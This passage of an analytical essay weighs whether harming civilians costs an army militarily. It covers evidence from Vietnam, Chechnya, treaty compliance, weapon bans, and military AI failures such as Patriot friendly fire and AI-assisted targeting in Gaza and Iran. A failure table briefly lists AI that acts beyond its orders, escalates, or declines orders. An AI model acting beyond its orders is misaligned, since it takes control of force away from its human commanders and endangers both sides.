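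Aircraft bombed hamlets under full Viet Cong control about ten times as often as those under full government control, so the government may have been losing the bombed hamlets anyway. Kocher and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing closely matched hamlets. They also used control in July and August to predict the bombing in September, then measured how the predicted bombing affected control in December. Both methods indicated that bombing increased Viet Cong control, but the second assumes that earlier Viet Cong strength affected December only through the bombing or through control in September. That assumption could easily be false if the Viet Cong had a hidden network of supporters.

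### The rounding rule

Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, raise this objection and address it using the way a 1960s computer rounded security scores. From July 1969, advisers answered 169 questions about security, politics and the economy in each hamlet. A mainframe turned most of the answers into 19 partial scores between 1 and 5, rounded each to a whole number, and combined them into a single grade from A (very secure) to E. Planners saw the final grade but not the decimals behind it, and considered it, among other factors, when allocating air strikes.

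Dell and Querubin illustrate the effect with a simplified system of two partial scores. A hamlet with scores of 4.7 and 4.49 gets a 5 and a 4 after rounding. The computer averages these and rounds down, so the hamlet gets a B. A hamlet with 4.7 and 4.50 gets two 5s and an A. The two hamlets are practically identical, but the first is more likely to be hit by an air strike. Comparing many such pairs comes close to an experiment that assigns air strikes at random.

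The computer did not save the unrounded scores. Dell and Querubin rebuilt them from the original answers, preserved on data tapes, and the scoring formulas, which they found in papers at an army base. Hamlets just below a threshold had been similar to those just above it, but aircraft then bombed the lower-scoring hamlets more often. The grade did not have this effect on ground troops. During a trial in 1969, the computer produced grades but nobody circulated them, and hamlets on either side of a threshold fared alike.

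The table gives the estimated effect of going from no bombing to the average amount.

| Outcome in the hamlet or village | Change in probability, percentage points |
|---|---|
| The Viet Cong has a local guerrilla squad | +27 |
| The Viet Cong's political branch is active | +25 |
| The Viet Cong attacks local forces, officials or civilians | +9 |
| The local government collects taxes | −25 |
| Children have access to a primary school | −16 |

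Guerrilla squads existed in 38 per cent of cases on average, so an increase of 27 points is very large. The squads were made up of local part-time fighters, which means the Viet Cong had not simply moved troops in from elsewhere. Separate military records and opinion surveys showed similar patterns. Bombing also made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its grade the next quarter and made planners more likely to bomb it again.

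The study's results apply only to bombing that planners directed at a place because its summary score was low. They do not cover attacks based on good intelligence, because planners who knew that a Viet Cong headquarters was in a village would have bombed it whatever its score. The aircraft were also imprecise. Half the bombs from an F-105, a common American bomber, could be expected to land within 447 feet (136 metres) of the target, which was accurate enough to hit a village but not a particular house in it.

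Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets on either side of a military boundary. The US Army relied on heavy firepower on one side, while the Marines on the other placed small units in villages and built schools and clinics. The Viet Cong attacked less on the Marines' side, and people there thought better of the Americans and their own government. Other differences between the two services may have contributed to these results, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one based on rounding.

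### Russian shells in Chechnya

Lyall's study of Chechnya found the opposite. Russia invaded in 1999 to crush a separatist movement, and by mid-2000 the rebels had switched from open battle to ambushes and mines. Lyall collected reports of 159 artillery strikes on or near settlements between 2000 and 2005, which killed at least 265 people.

Nearly three-quarters of the shells came from a base at Shali, whose gunners followed a doctrine of firing at random times to keep rebels from moving freely. The rest came from a base at Khankala, mostly because soldiers were drunk or made mistakes. The shells therefore hit villages almost at random. Lyall paired each shelled village with one that was not shelled in that period but was similar in size, poverty, terrain, earlier rebel attacks and earlier Russian raids.

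The shelled villages averaged 2.11 rebel attacks in the 90 days before a strike and 1.50 in the 90 days after. In the comparison villages, the average fell only from 2.15 to 2.05. The shelling therefore appears to have prevented about half an attack per strike, a 24 per cent reduction. Lyall estimates that the strikes together saved the lives of about 71 Russian soldiers and allied Chechen fighters, with a plausible range of 25 to 120.

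Lyall found no rise in attacks in villages within five kilometres of those struck, which suggests that rebels had not just moved next door. He also found that the risk of a first attack was highest in the two weeks after a strike and then declined, which is evidence against anger having built up slowly. These checks don't rule out that some men went to fight in another part of Chechnya or waited a year to take revenge. Lyall warns against extending a 90-day result to the outcome of a war.

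Attacks fell after the shelling, but the reason is less clear. Lyall's theory is that villagers turned against the rebels for putting them in danger, but he had no direct data on what the villagers thought. His sources describe villagers who petitioned the Russians to stop and blamed drunken gunners for the shelling. Villagers could blame the Russians and still press the rebels to fight elsewhere, if the rebels were the only ones who would listen.

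### Killing on a larger scale

An average of fewer than two known deaths per strike is low by the standards of many guerrilla wars. In 2004 Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Dylan Balch-Lindsay compared wars worldwide since 1945 and found that governments had committed mass killings of civilians more often in guerrilla wars than in conventional ones. Kocher and colleagues repeated the analysis and got the same result. Mass killing was also more common where the insurgents posed a greater military threat.

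That pattern shows when governments turn to mass killing, but not whether it helps them, since desperate governments may lose anyway. Single cases can also mislead. After German troops razed the Russian village of Liakhovo in the Second World War, the number of partisan bands in the region rose from 39 to 74. Lyall points out that the partisans had split their existing bands in half because large groups had become too dangerous, so the increase does not show that brutality created resistance.

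Some governments have beaten insurgents by removing the population they depended on. In the Boer War of 1899 to 1902, the British army burned farms in South Africa and moved their inhabitants into camps, where about 28,000 Boers died, most of them children. Thousands of black Africans died in separate camps. The Boer guerrillas, short of food and worn down by fortified lines and constant pursuit, accepted British rule. This strategy required a large army. Bombs that miss their targets will not empty a countryside by themselves, and Dell and Querubin found that bombing in Vietnam caused little migration. But local histories of one Mekong Delta province describe shelling that drove villagers into government camps and weakened the Viet Cong, so the effect may depend on how heavy and constant the fire is.

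A threshold could reconcile some of these findings. Zhukov (2023) concluded from a meta-analysis of many conflicts that government violence increases rebel violence up to a certain level and suppresses it above that level. According to Inkstick's *A Desert Called Peace Part II*, Zhukov studied 35,130 incidents of government violence and 9,451 of rebel violence in Chechnya between 2000 and 2012, then checked the pattern against data from 71 other countries. A government just below the threshold is in the worst position, because it has angered people without making rebellion impossible.

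If Zhukov is right, s depends on how much harm is done. It is positive when the harm is moderate and can turn negative when the harm is extreme. Few armies could know the threshold in advance, and a government that underestimated it would have killed a great many people and strengthened its enemy.

### Why the results differ

The studies measured different things over different periods.

| War | What the study measured | Period after the harm | Result |
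|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Attacks in a district | 1 to 5 weeks | More attacks |
| Afghanistan | Insurgent violence in a district | 6 weeks to 6 months | More violence |
| Vietnam, 1969 | Control of a hamlet | 3 months | Viet Cong gained |
| Vietnam, 1969 to 1973 | Guerrilla squads, attacks and local government | 3 months to several years | Viet Cong gained |
| Chechnya | Attacks at a village | 90 days | Fewer attacks |

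Kocher and colleagues suggest that they disagree with Lyall partly because they measured insurgent control and he measured attacks. A village with no attacks may be one that the insurgents control completely, since they have nobody there to attack. That is a good reason to measure control, but it cannot fully explain the disagreement. Attacks rose in Iraq, and in Vietnam Dell and Querubin found that bombing increased both the Viet Cong's presence and its attacks. The idea also fits Chechnya poorly, because the rebels there had shrunk from at least 10,000 fighters to between 500 and 750 by 2005 and were not taking over the country.

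The Iraqi and Chechen reactions point in opposite directions, and the time horizon does not explain the difference either, because both results are short-term. The Iraqi reaction came within a week and the Chechen one within three months. None of the studies follows the children of people who died or can show how the killing affected the war as a whole. In Vietnam, the bombing worked against the government in the places it hit, but the government was still gaining ground across the country in late 1969. North Vietnam's army ended the war in 1975 with a conventional invasion.

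The insurgents' organisation probably explains more. In Chechnya, rebel groups recruited from particular villages and answered largely to local commanders, so the fighters' neighbours had some influence over them. The Viet Cong had a party hierarchy and support from North Vietnam, so villagers who wanted its fighters to leave had little leverage. The Americans used leaflets to tell these unarmed villagers to drive the guerrillas out, which the army had failed to do.

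The effect of civilian casualties also depends on whether people have another side they can accept. In Iraq, Condra and Shapiro found that the reaction against insurgents was strongest in districts where religious and ethnic groups mixed and some residents already preferred the government. They found no such reaction in Sunni districts, where the insurgency was most popular. In Vietnam, many people saw the Americans as successors to the French colonial rulers. But a foreign or hated army does not always suffer for the harm it does. Russia did not in Chechnya, though few Chechens can have thought well of it. It had Chechen allies who knew the villages, and it depended less on voluntary tips than the Americans did in Iraq.

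### The likely range of s

Harming civilians probably does serious damage to an army's own war effort when the army needs information from them and its enemy has a secure organisation that can take them in. American bombing in Vietnam is the clearest case. Such an army has the strongest selfish reason to want a weapon that can tell civilians from fighters. But a camera alone would not be enough, because a part-time guerrilla without a rifle looks like any other farmer. The weapon would also need local knowledge, which people withhold from an army that kills carelessly.

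Elsewhere s is small or close to zero. In the less urban districts of Iraq, Condra and Shapiro found no increase in attacks after the Coalition killed civilians. The Taliban seem to have suffered little for killing bystanders. People who have already chosen a side, or who are too frightened or isolated to act, can do little to punish whoever harms them.

The case for a negative s is strongest where the insurgents are weak and local and the government can wait out people's anger, as in Chechnya, or where the government is willing to remove the inhabitants. Such a government may find that distinguishing poorly between insurgents and civilians does it no military harm, and that random fire, which needs no intelligence, protects its soldiers for a few months at a time.

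## What the law itself costs a user, and why bans mislead as evidence

A government that loses nothing on the battlefield by harming civilians may still suffer, because others enforce the rule it broke. The enemy may retaliate, allies may refuse to help, manufacturers may stop production and courts may try the commanders. Some of these consequences result from the harm, so they belong to sH in the sum. Others raise L or C even if the weapon never hurts a civilian.

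Blanchard treated an unlawful weapon's lack of military advantage as a reason not to ban it. That reasoning fails if the weapon is worth less only because states have banned it, since repealing the ban would restore its value. A weapon's poor record therefore supports his argument only if it would have been poor without the law.

### Retaliation

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) describes a German bayonet from the First World War whose saw teeth, meant for cutting wood, reportedly caused terrible wounds. Germany withdrew it after reports that British and French troops would torture and kill any German they caught with one. A plain bayonet was as good in a fight, so even a small extra danger to the soldier was reason enough to give up the saw teeth.

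Retaliation has less effect on a user who values the weapon highly. On 19 June 1945 American bombers destroyed 22 per cent of the buildings in the Japanese city of Fukuoka. On 15 August, after hearing the emperor announce the surrender, Japanese officers there beheaded seventeen captured American airmen. A 1942 Japanese law had made air raids on Japan punishable by death, but it did not stop them. Colonel Yoshinao Sato, who led the killings, later testified that the law was meant to frighten American mothers into starting an anti-war movement.

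In *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009), the political scientist James Morrow uses the Fukuoka killings to introduce a study of wars between states, from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. He and his assistants rated how well each state kept the rules towards each enemy it fought, on subjects such as gas, bombing, prisoners and civilians. Of 947 ratings based on evidence, 41 per cent showed no violations and 6 per cent showed major violations so frequent that the rule was meaningless.

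In over 90 per cent of cases, the two enemies were no more than one step apart on a four-step scale, but random pairing of the 947 ratings would put about 74 per cent of pairs that close. The exact matches are better evidence, since enemies had the same rating in 54 per cent of cases, compared with about 32 per cent under random pairing.

A bitter war can also make both sides behave badly without either one copying the other. Morrow used statistical methods to separate the two effects and still found that violations by one side led to violations by the other. This response was between 28 and 162 per cent stronger when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty. He stresses that the response was not tit for tat and often failed to keep either side within the rules.

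Of the subjects Morrow compared, gas had the best record of compliance and the treatment of civilians had the worst. He argues that this is because soldiers cannot use gas unless their commanders issue it, whereas any soldier with a rifle can kill a civilian. A government whose civilians are killed may not know whether the enemy ordered it, which makes it hard to respond in a way that restores restraint. Civilians also usually cannot fight back. Fear of retaliation therefore gives the least protection to the rule of distinction, which is the focus of most of the debate about autonomous weapons.

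A side also needs the means to retaliate. North Korea did not retaliate for the extensive bombing of its cities in the Korean War, because it had no real ability to do so. Among the cases where one side frequently committed major violations and the other largely kept the rules, Morrow found only seven in which the second side seemed to have chosen restraint, all concerning the treatment of wounded soldiers. A strong state fighting a weak one can therefore expect to avoid most retaliation.

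The treatment of prisoners in the Second World War shows how hard it is to identify reciprocity in a single case. In *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of Morrow's later book, Chilton points out that Germany had ratified the treaties on prisoners but treated those taken in the west very differently from those taken in the east. More than half of the Soviet prisoners died, compared with a few per cent of the British and Americans. The Soviet Union had not joined the 1929 convention on prisoners and treated German captives badly, so the contrast fits Morrow's theory. But it fits Nazi racial policy at least as well, since German planners had expected millions of people in the east to starve.

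### Do treaties save civilians?

If the consequences of breaking a treaty were serious enough to deter its members, they should kill fewer civilians than other states do. Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006), in *Covenants Without the Sword*, studied all wars between states from 1900 to 2003 and found that states that had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions intentionally killed as many civilians as states that had not. The result was the same for democracies, and for wars in which both sides belonged to the treaty. States killed significantly more civilians in long wars, wars of attrition, wars against guerrillas, and wars they fought for expansive aims such as conquest.

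States that already intend to spare civilians should be the most willing to join, which would make members look better even if the treaties did nothing. The lack of any difference between members and non-members is therefore stronger evidence that joining changes little. It does not show that the law has no effect, because customary rules and public opinion may also restrain states outside the treaties.

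Morrow's results are somewhat more favourable to treaties. His article *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) reports that democracies that had ratified a treaty were more likely to comply with it, while ratification made no difference for other states. But he combined several subjects, whereas Valentino and colleagues studied only the killing of civilians, where Morrow also found the worst record of compliance. A treaty may well protect prisoners or discourage the use of gas but do little for people in a besieged town.

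### Allies, bases and suppliers

Finland's return to anti-personnel mines has created a disadvantage for it before any of the mines has hurt anyone. Sweden, its neighbour and NATO ally, still belongs to the treaty banning these mines, which forbids members to help anyone else do what it prohibits. Savolainen's study for FOI found that Sweden's strict reading of the treaty will be a particular problem for cooperation between the two armies.

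According to Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI says that Finland’s mine reintroduction creates legal hurdles for Swedish forces* (2026), Swedish forces cannot transport the mines, help plan activities that will involve them, or operate in sectors where the Finns have laid them. Swedish personnel who did so could face criminal liability. Sweden leads NATO's land force in Finland, so the Finns might have to choose between mining a sector and having the allied force help defend it. To use invented numbers, if the mines add 5 to the defence and the Swedish troops would have added 8, laying the mines leaves Finland worse off by 3.

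For now, the mine ban treaty lowers the value of Finland's mines even though Finland has left it. How much it lowers their value depends on Sweden's interpretation as much as on the treaty itself. When Britain and Canada joined the treaty, they declared that taking part in joint operations with a non-member would not by itself count as helping it to use mines. Sweden could move towards that view, and Savolainen expects the allies to need a solution quickly.

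A ban can also restrict where a user may store or move its weapons. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Stohl warned in *Lessons Learned* that Qatar, a possible headquarters for the war, might break the mine ban if it let American mines cross its territory. She did not report that Qatar had refused anything.

The effect on manufacturers is better documented. On 30 August 2016 the American company Textron announced that it would stop making the CBU-105, the last cluster munition in production in the United States. In its official filing, quoted by Inside Defense, Textron cited reduced orders and said that its sales had relied on foreign customers and required approval from the government and Congress. It said the "current political environment" had made that approval hard to get. Abramson and Jensen (2016), in *Textron to Halt Cluster Bomb Production*, explain that the Obama administration had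 suspended cluster munition transfers to Saudi Arabia that May, after the weapons caused civilian casualties in Yemen. In June the House of Representatives came within twelve votes of barring government funds for authorising such transfers.

Groups that had campaigned for Textron to stop making cluster munitions took much of the credit when it did. Human Rights Watch's *Statement during Open Society Foundations Event* (2016) called the existence of the cluster munitions treaty "crucial", and Stop Explosive Investments' *Textron to end the production of cluster munitions* said that pressure from the financial sector had probably contributed. But according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States*, the US government last budgeted money for new cluster munitions in 2007, the year before states signed the treaty. Textron had therefore already lost its home customer for new orders,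 and stigma hurt it mainly by making exports difficult.

The pressure also fell on the least indiscriminate product of its kind. The CBU-105 releases submunitions that search for vehicles, and it was the only cluster munition that the United States said met the country's limit of 1 per cent duds, although researchers in Yemen found some submunitions that had failed. Older bomblets with much higher dud rates stayed in American depots and were available to send to Ukraine seven years later, so stigma had made it harder to produce new cluster munitions without making it harder to fire old ones.

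Prosecution is the least reliable of these consequences, because it usually requires the user to lose. An American commission convicted Sato and 24 other Japanese officers of murdering prisoners, but nobody stood trial for burning Fukuoka. A commander who expects to win can largely ignore this risk, and one who expects to lose may have more urgent worries. A soldier whose own country would prosecute, as Sweden might, has much more reason to take it seriously.

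### Why banned weapons look useless

Gas, germ weapons, and bullets that leave undetectable fragments are all illegal, and none of them has won a war. The way states choose what to ban could produce such a list even if illegality and uselessness were unrelated, so the list may support Blanchard less than it seems to.

Suppose that 20 weapons can discriminate and 20 cannot, and that half of each group are useful. The ability to discriminate then makes no difference to usefulness. If states ban only weapons that are both indiscriminate and useless, the banned list contains ten weapons, all useless, while 20 of the 30 lawful weapons are useful. Anyone who compared the two lists would conclude that unlawful weapons are less useful, but the lists differ because states kept the ten indiscriminate weapons that were useful.

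Real states seem to behave roughly this way. Watts examined attempts to regulate weapons from poison to nuclear bombs and identified six traits that affect whether states accept limits.

| Trait | When states accept limits more readily | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | The weapon gives little new access to the enemy and is unlikely to bring victory | Undetectable fragments |
| Novelty | Mixed record | Early limits on gas, but not on nuclear weapons |
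| Deployment | Few armies have the weapon in service | Blinding lasers |
| Medical compatibility | Field hospitals cannot treat the wounds in the usual way | Fragments that X-rays miss |
| Disruptiveness | The weapon does not threaten to upset the balance of power | The ban on the crossbow, a disruptive weapon, failed |
| Notoriety | The public detests the weapon | Anti-personnel mines |

Watts ranks effectiveness first among the traits that help a weapon resist a ban, because humanitarian concern has seldom persuaded states to give up a weapon that works well. Another trait is access, the ability to reach enemies who were previously safe. A weapon can resist a ban but tolerate limits on its use. Flamethrowers and other incendiaries cause dreadful suffering, but they reach soldiers inside bunkers, so states have limited their use near civilians without banning them. Watts accepts that politics,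 religion or the personalities at a conference may matter more than any trait of the weapon.

Scharre and Lamberth agree that military value matters most. They say states weigh it against a weapon's "horribleness", which includes cruelty to soldiers, harm to civilians and danger to political stability. An agreement must also be workable, which means that the rule is clear, states can obey it in practice and see whether others do, and not too many states have to agree.

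In Scharre and Lamberth's list of historical attempts to restrict weapons, those meant to protect civilians, as the law of distinction is, fared worse than those meant to prevent unnecessary suffering. Of the ten attempts with known results that aimed only to prevent unnecessary suffering, such as the bans on poisoned and expanding bullets, only the 1899 ban on gas shells failed outright. Eight attempts aimed only to reduce civilian casualties, and Scharre and Lamberth rate just two of these as generally successful, the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. The others, including the rules on submarines and on bombing cities, collapsed, lapsed, never came into force or had mixed results.

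States may find the first kind of rule easier to keep because they give up little by following it. A bullet that leaves glass in a wound disables a soldier no better than an ordinary one. Rules that protect civilians often forbid attacks that would help the attacker. Both successes have also weakened since Scharre and Lamberth compiled their list in 2022, as the withdrawals by Russia's neighbours show. Those withdrawals suggest that after the Cold War, many governments may have felt they were giving up mines they weren't using anyway. Finland was an exception because its planners did rely on mines, but it raised the possibility of leaving as early as 2014.

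The list of lawful weapons is misleading too, because some weapons remain legal for reasons unrelated to their value. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a later version of Scharre and Lamberth's study, quotes Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on the problem of inspection. A state that lets inspectors confirm it has no forbidden weapons may also reveal weaknesses a rival could exploit. States may therefore refuse to ban a weapon of little use because they cannot safely check each other's arsenals.

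### Price's reply

The argument so far assumes that armies first judge a weapon's usefulness and the law then follows. Richard Price argues that the taboo against gas influences that judgement. An army that never expects to use a weapon does not train with it, improve it or plan around it. When officers later report that the weapon is not much use, they may be right, but only because the army has neglected it.

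The 1899 ban on gas shells did precede their use in any major war, though it left a loophole for the cylinders that Germany used in 1915. Price's account also fits what happened when states ignored the taboo. Iraq made gas far more useful through five years of practice, and Russia found that small drones could deliver tear gas to a single dugout. An army obeying the ban would not have looked for the military value that both armies found.

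But neglect cannot explain why gas became mainly a supporting weapon in the First World War, because the great powers spent heavily on it during that war. Taboo may have kept gas from improving after the war, but its limits were already clear by then.

Expanding bullets support Price more clearly. They flatten when they hit, and the 1899 declaration banned them in war. Police forces use them regularly, partly because they are less likely to pass through the target and hit a bystander. So the ban covers a bullet that its users value and that may be safer for bystanders. Scharre and Lamberth write that the choice of which weapons count as inhumane is "not always logical", since new bans tend to build on old ones. Tear gas, which police may use but armies may not, is another example.

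### Blinding lasers

In 1995 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. According to Watts, no state had yet put one into service, although most major powers were believed to have military laser programmes. The case can therefore show what states do when they have no combat experience to guide them.

The view that states give up only what they do not need explains the ban on blinding lasers well. The United States had at least ten laser systems in development, but most seem to have been meant to disable optical equipment, which the ban allows. The ban also allows "dazzlers", which blind people temporarily. A soldier who cannot see for a minute cannot aim, so armies kept much of the military benefit.

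States that accepted the ban on blinding lasers did give up some range. Once a laser beam has begun to spread, its intensity falls with the square of the distance, so a dazzler that is only just safe for the eyes at 100 metres is one twenty-fifth as intense at 500. An army willing to blind people permanently could turn up the power and disable them from much further away. The ban covers only lasers designed to blind, so an army may still use a laser that sometimes blinds by accident.

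Price's view better explains why states objected to this injury in particular. Blinding a soldier causes less harm than killing one, and killing is legal. Scharre and Lamberth find the reasoning strange and think blinding lasers would have had military value. They reported in 2022 that nobody had fielded any, although many armed forces could have built them.

States probably accepted the ban on blinding lasers because they gave up little by doing so, and distaste for the injury may have helped sustain it. No army has used these lasers on any scale, so nobody can say how useful they would be in battle, and an early ban prevents armies from finding out. The ban is also no evidence that indiscriminate weapons are useless, because a soldier can aim a blinding laser at one person's eyes.

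### The weapons compared

The last column below gives the order of events and counts a loss of value only where there was some sign of one, either from users or from events. Germ weapons are the only case in which a major power clearly renounced a weapon as having little military value before a treaty banned possession, and even then an earlier treaty had already banned their use.

| Weapon | Ability to discriminate | Value to the user | Legal fate | Which came first, the ban or the loss of value |
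|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided bombing of cities | Poor | Limited in Germany, greater in Japan | 1907 ban on bombing undefended towns, stricter rules in 1977 | Ban, which states broke |
| Guided bombs | Good if the target is correctly identified | High | Lawful | Neither |
| V-1 flying bomb | Almost none | Moderate, because it tied down defences | No specific ban; 1977 rules forbid such attacks | Loss of value, as better missiles replaced it |
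| Poison gas | Poor, but better from small drones | High against people without masks, modest against trained armies | Bans in 1899, 1925 and 1993 | Ban, before masks reduced its value |
| Germ weapons | Very poor | Doubtful and little tested | Ban on use in 1925, on possession in 1972 | Ban on use, then American renunciation in 1969, then ban on possession |
| Anti-personnel mines | None | High for a defender who can cover them with fire, low or negative for an attacker | Ban in 1997, five withdrawals since 2025 | Apparent loss of value after the Cold War, since reversed |
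| Cluster munitions | Poor in towns, none for duds | High against troops in the open, lower where the user must advance | Ban in 2008 without the main military powers | Ban, with no general loss of value |
| Submarines against merchant ships | Fair, but checking a ship was dangerous | High, unless attacks brought in a powerful neutral | Rules restated in 1930 and 1936, then ignored | Rules, with no loss of value |
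| Magnetic, acoustic and pressure sea mines | Almost none | High in a blockade | Outside the 1907 convention on contact mines | Neither |
| Nuclear weapons | Poor near cities | High for deterrence, doubtful for coercion | 2017 ban without any nuclear-armed state | Ban, with no loss of value |
| Blinding lasers | Good | Unknown | Ban in 1995 | Ban, before any test in war |

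## Which failures of military AI hurt the user

Unlike the weapons compared so far, AI systems can recommend targets, advise generals and refuse orders, and they can fail at each of these tasks. Whether armed forces drop a faulty system depends largely on whom the fault harms and how soon the user discovers it.

| Failure | Effect on the sum | Who pays first | When the user finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
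| Attacks its own side | L rises | The user's troops | Usually the same day |
| Misses or attacks a decoy | B falls | The user | At once for a miss, perhaps never for a decoy |
| Hits civilians while the mission counts as a success | H rises, and the user pays only the share s | Civilians | Late, or only if someone looks |
| Acts beyond its orders or escalates | L and H rise | Both sides | At once for an act, often too late for bad advice |
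| Declines an order | B falls | The user | At once |

### Patriot shoots down allied aircraft

Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* calls automation a compelling feature for missile defence because an incoming missile leaves a crew very little time to respond. The American Patriot system has a semi-automatic mode, in which the crew orders each launch, and an automatic mode, in which the computer launches unless the crew stops it. John Hawley, a psychologist who first worked with Patriot in the late 1970s, describes it in a 2017 paper for the think tank CNAS as one of the first American systems to use "lethal autonomy" in combat.

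A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's record in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports its main findings. Patriots appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, but they also shot down a British and an American fighter, killing three airmen. A Patriot radar mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed the radar.

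Paul Scharre describes the two shootdowns in his book *Army of None* (2018). In the first, the computer classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the crew fired in what they thought was self-defence. In the second, the computers displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer told the crew to make the launchers ready, and because the battery was in automatic mode, it fired at once and hit a US Navy jet.

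The Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements, which matches two aircraft among eleven targets. But coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the war, so Patriot shot down about one aircraft for every 20,000 flights. Friendly aircraft made up a large share of its targets because there were thousands of friendly flights for each Iraqi missile. An error that rare is also hard to find in advance, since a trial with 100 friendly flights would have about a half per cent chance of revealing it.

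Allied pilots noticed the problem immediately. According to The National Interest's *Fact*, they became much more stressed within Patriot's range, and some had to swerve and call for help when its radar locked onto them. The system therefore deprived the coalition of freedom of action as well as two aircraft, and both losses belong to L.

The board blamed Patriot's failures on too much autonomy, poorly performing identification systems and an inability to combine data from different sensors, SpaceNews reports. The army's air defence chief worried about the crews' "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces the cause further back, to a disconnect between the soldiers who used the software and the contractors who developed it. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares Patriot with the US Navy's Aegis system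 and concludes that organisations can use similar technology very differently.

The fault was already known. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the board as saying that the fault was "not exactly a surprise" and that it was puzzling that it had never led to "a robust fix". So an armed force may leave a fault in place for years in peacetime, even one that endangers its own pilots.

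After the war the army changed Patriot's software and procedures but kept the weapon. The Arms Control Association reports that the board had called it a "substantial success" and wanted it to be more mobile. Ukraine has since relied on Patriot against ballistic missiles, and in January 2026 its manufacturer agreed with the Pentagon to more than triple production of the newest interceptor. Friendly fire is still a danger. It brought down three American F-15s over Kuwait in 2026, and New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* leaves open whether a Kuwaiti fighter or a Patriot was responsible.

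### Drones that fly the last stretch themselves

When an attack drone misses, its crew usually knows within seconds, and Ukraine has worked hard to reduce misses. In the most common AI solution, the pilot chooses the target by marking a vehicle on the screen, and software steers the drone for the last few hundred metres, where jamming or low ground often cuts the radio link.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, reported in March 2025 that such guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. These are estimates from the field, not from a controlled trial. At a hit rate of 15 per cent, an attacker needs 15 drones for a 90 per cent chance of at least one hit, and at 75 per cent the attacker needs two. If a drone costs $500 and the guidance adds $100 (round figures for illustration),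 the cost of the drones needed falls from $7,500 to $1,200.

This software is useful even though it has no legal judgement. It takes over the steering, which a pilot cannot do without a picture. The pilot still makes the legal judgements, which Blanchard thought machines would be unable to make. But once the link is lost, nobody can call off the attack if a civilian car pulls up beside the target.

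Jamming during the last stretch of flight does little against such a drone, so Russian troops also hang nets over roads, weld cages onto vehicles, use smoke and shoot at drones with shotguns. These defences may lower the hit rate again, as jamming did for the Excalibur shell. Both armies also fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre. Radio jamming cannot affect them, and a person keeps watching until impact, so an army can get around jamming without giving up human control. The fibre adds weight and can snag.

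In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service described a Russian drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets by itself. Neither side has published a reliable hit rate for it.

It is harder for a crew to notice that their weapon hit a decoy than that it missed. The last picture from a drone diving onto a wooden howitzer may look much like one from a drone diving onto a real gun, and the crew may record a kill, as NATO's pilots did after hitting decoys in Kosovo. The user has then wasted a drone and doesn't learn from the error.

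### Target lists in Gaza

Strikes that kill civilians along with their intended target can also look like successes to the user. The best-known example is Israel's AI-assisted targeting in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an account in *+972 Magazine*, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that a system called Lavender rated how closely people's data resembled that of known militants and had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected fighters. The army approved it for wide use after a manual check of several hundred names found it right about 90 per cent of the time. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to make sure it belonged to a man.

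The officers also said that in the first weeks of the war the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander. It often bombed militants at home, where they were easier to find, and used unguided bombs on junior ones to save expensive ammunition.

The army disputed this account. It said Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and that the army used no AI system to identify terrorists. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently and officers assessed proportionality for each strike. In December 2024 the *New York Times* reported that an order issued on the first day of the war had let officers risk up to 20 civilians per strike. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed but said they complied with the law.

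If the officers' account is right, the software's errors probably caused only a small part of the harm. Suppose an army strikes 100 people on the software's list, ten of them civilians listed by mistake, and each strike also kills three bystanders (an invented average, well below the reported limits). The strikes kill 90 fighters and 310 civilians. A perfect list would prevent the ten mistaken strikes and save 40 civilians. Better recognition would not save the other 270, who die because commanders accept their deaths.

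A 10 per cent error rate wastes one strike in ten, which is a modest loss of B for the user. Checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but careful checking at half an hour each would take 18,500 hours.

Israel did suffer some harm itself. In January 2025 Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, said that Hamas had recruited almost as many fighters as it had lost. For several months in 2025, Germany stopped approving arms exports for use in Gaza. The recruitment and the suspension followed from the war as a whole, including the hunger in Gaza, and nobody can say how much the targeting software contributed. Israel continued the war until the ceasefire of October 2025.

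### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, counted at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children.

People suspected AI early on because the American military was using the Maven Smart System to choose targets. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* traces the system to Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. The system combines satellite images, radar and other data so that officers can plan strikes in one program. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that American officials said the system had identified top-priority targets in Iran and helped choose the weapons.

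A preliminary American military inquiry found that the United States was responsible and that outdated data was the cause, according to The New York Times (2026). The school building had once belonged to the adjoining naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but was fenced off from it at some point between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled it a military target, and officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, used that data to set the missiles' coordinates. Officials told the newspaper that new technology was unlikely to be the cause.

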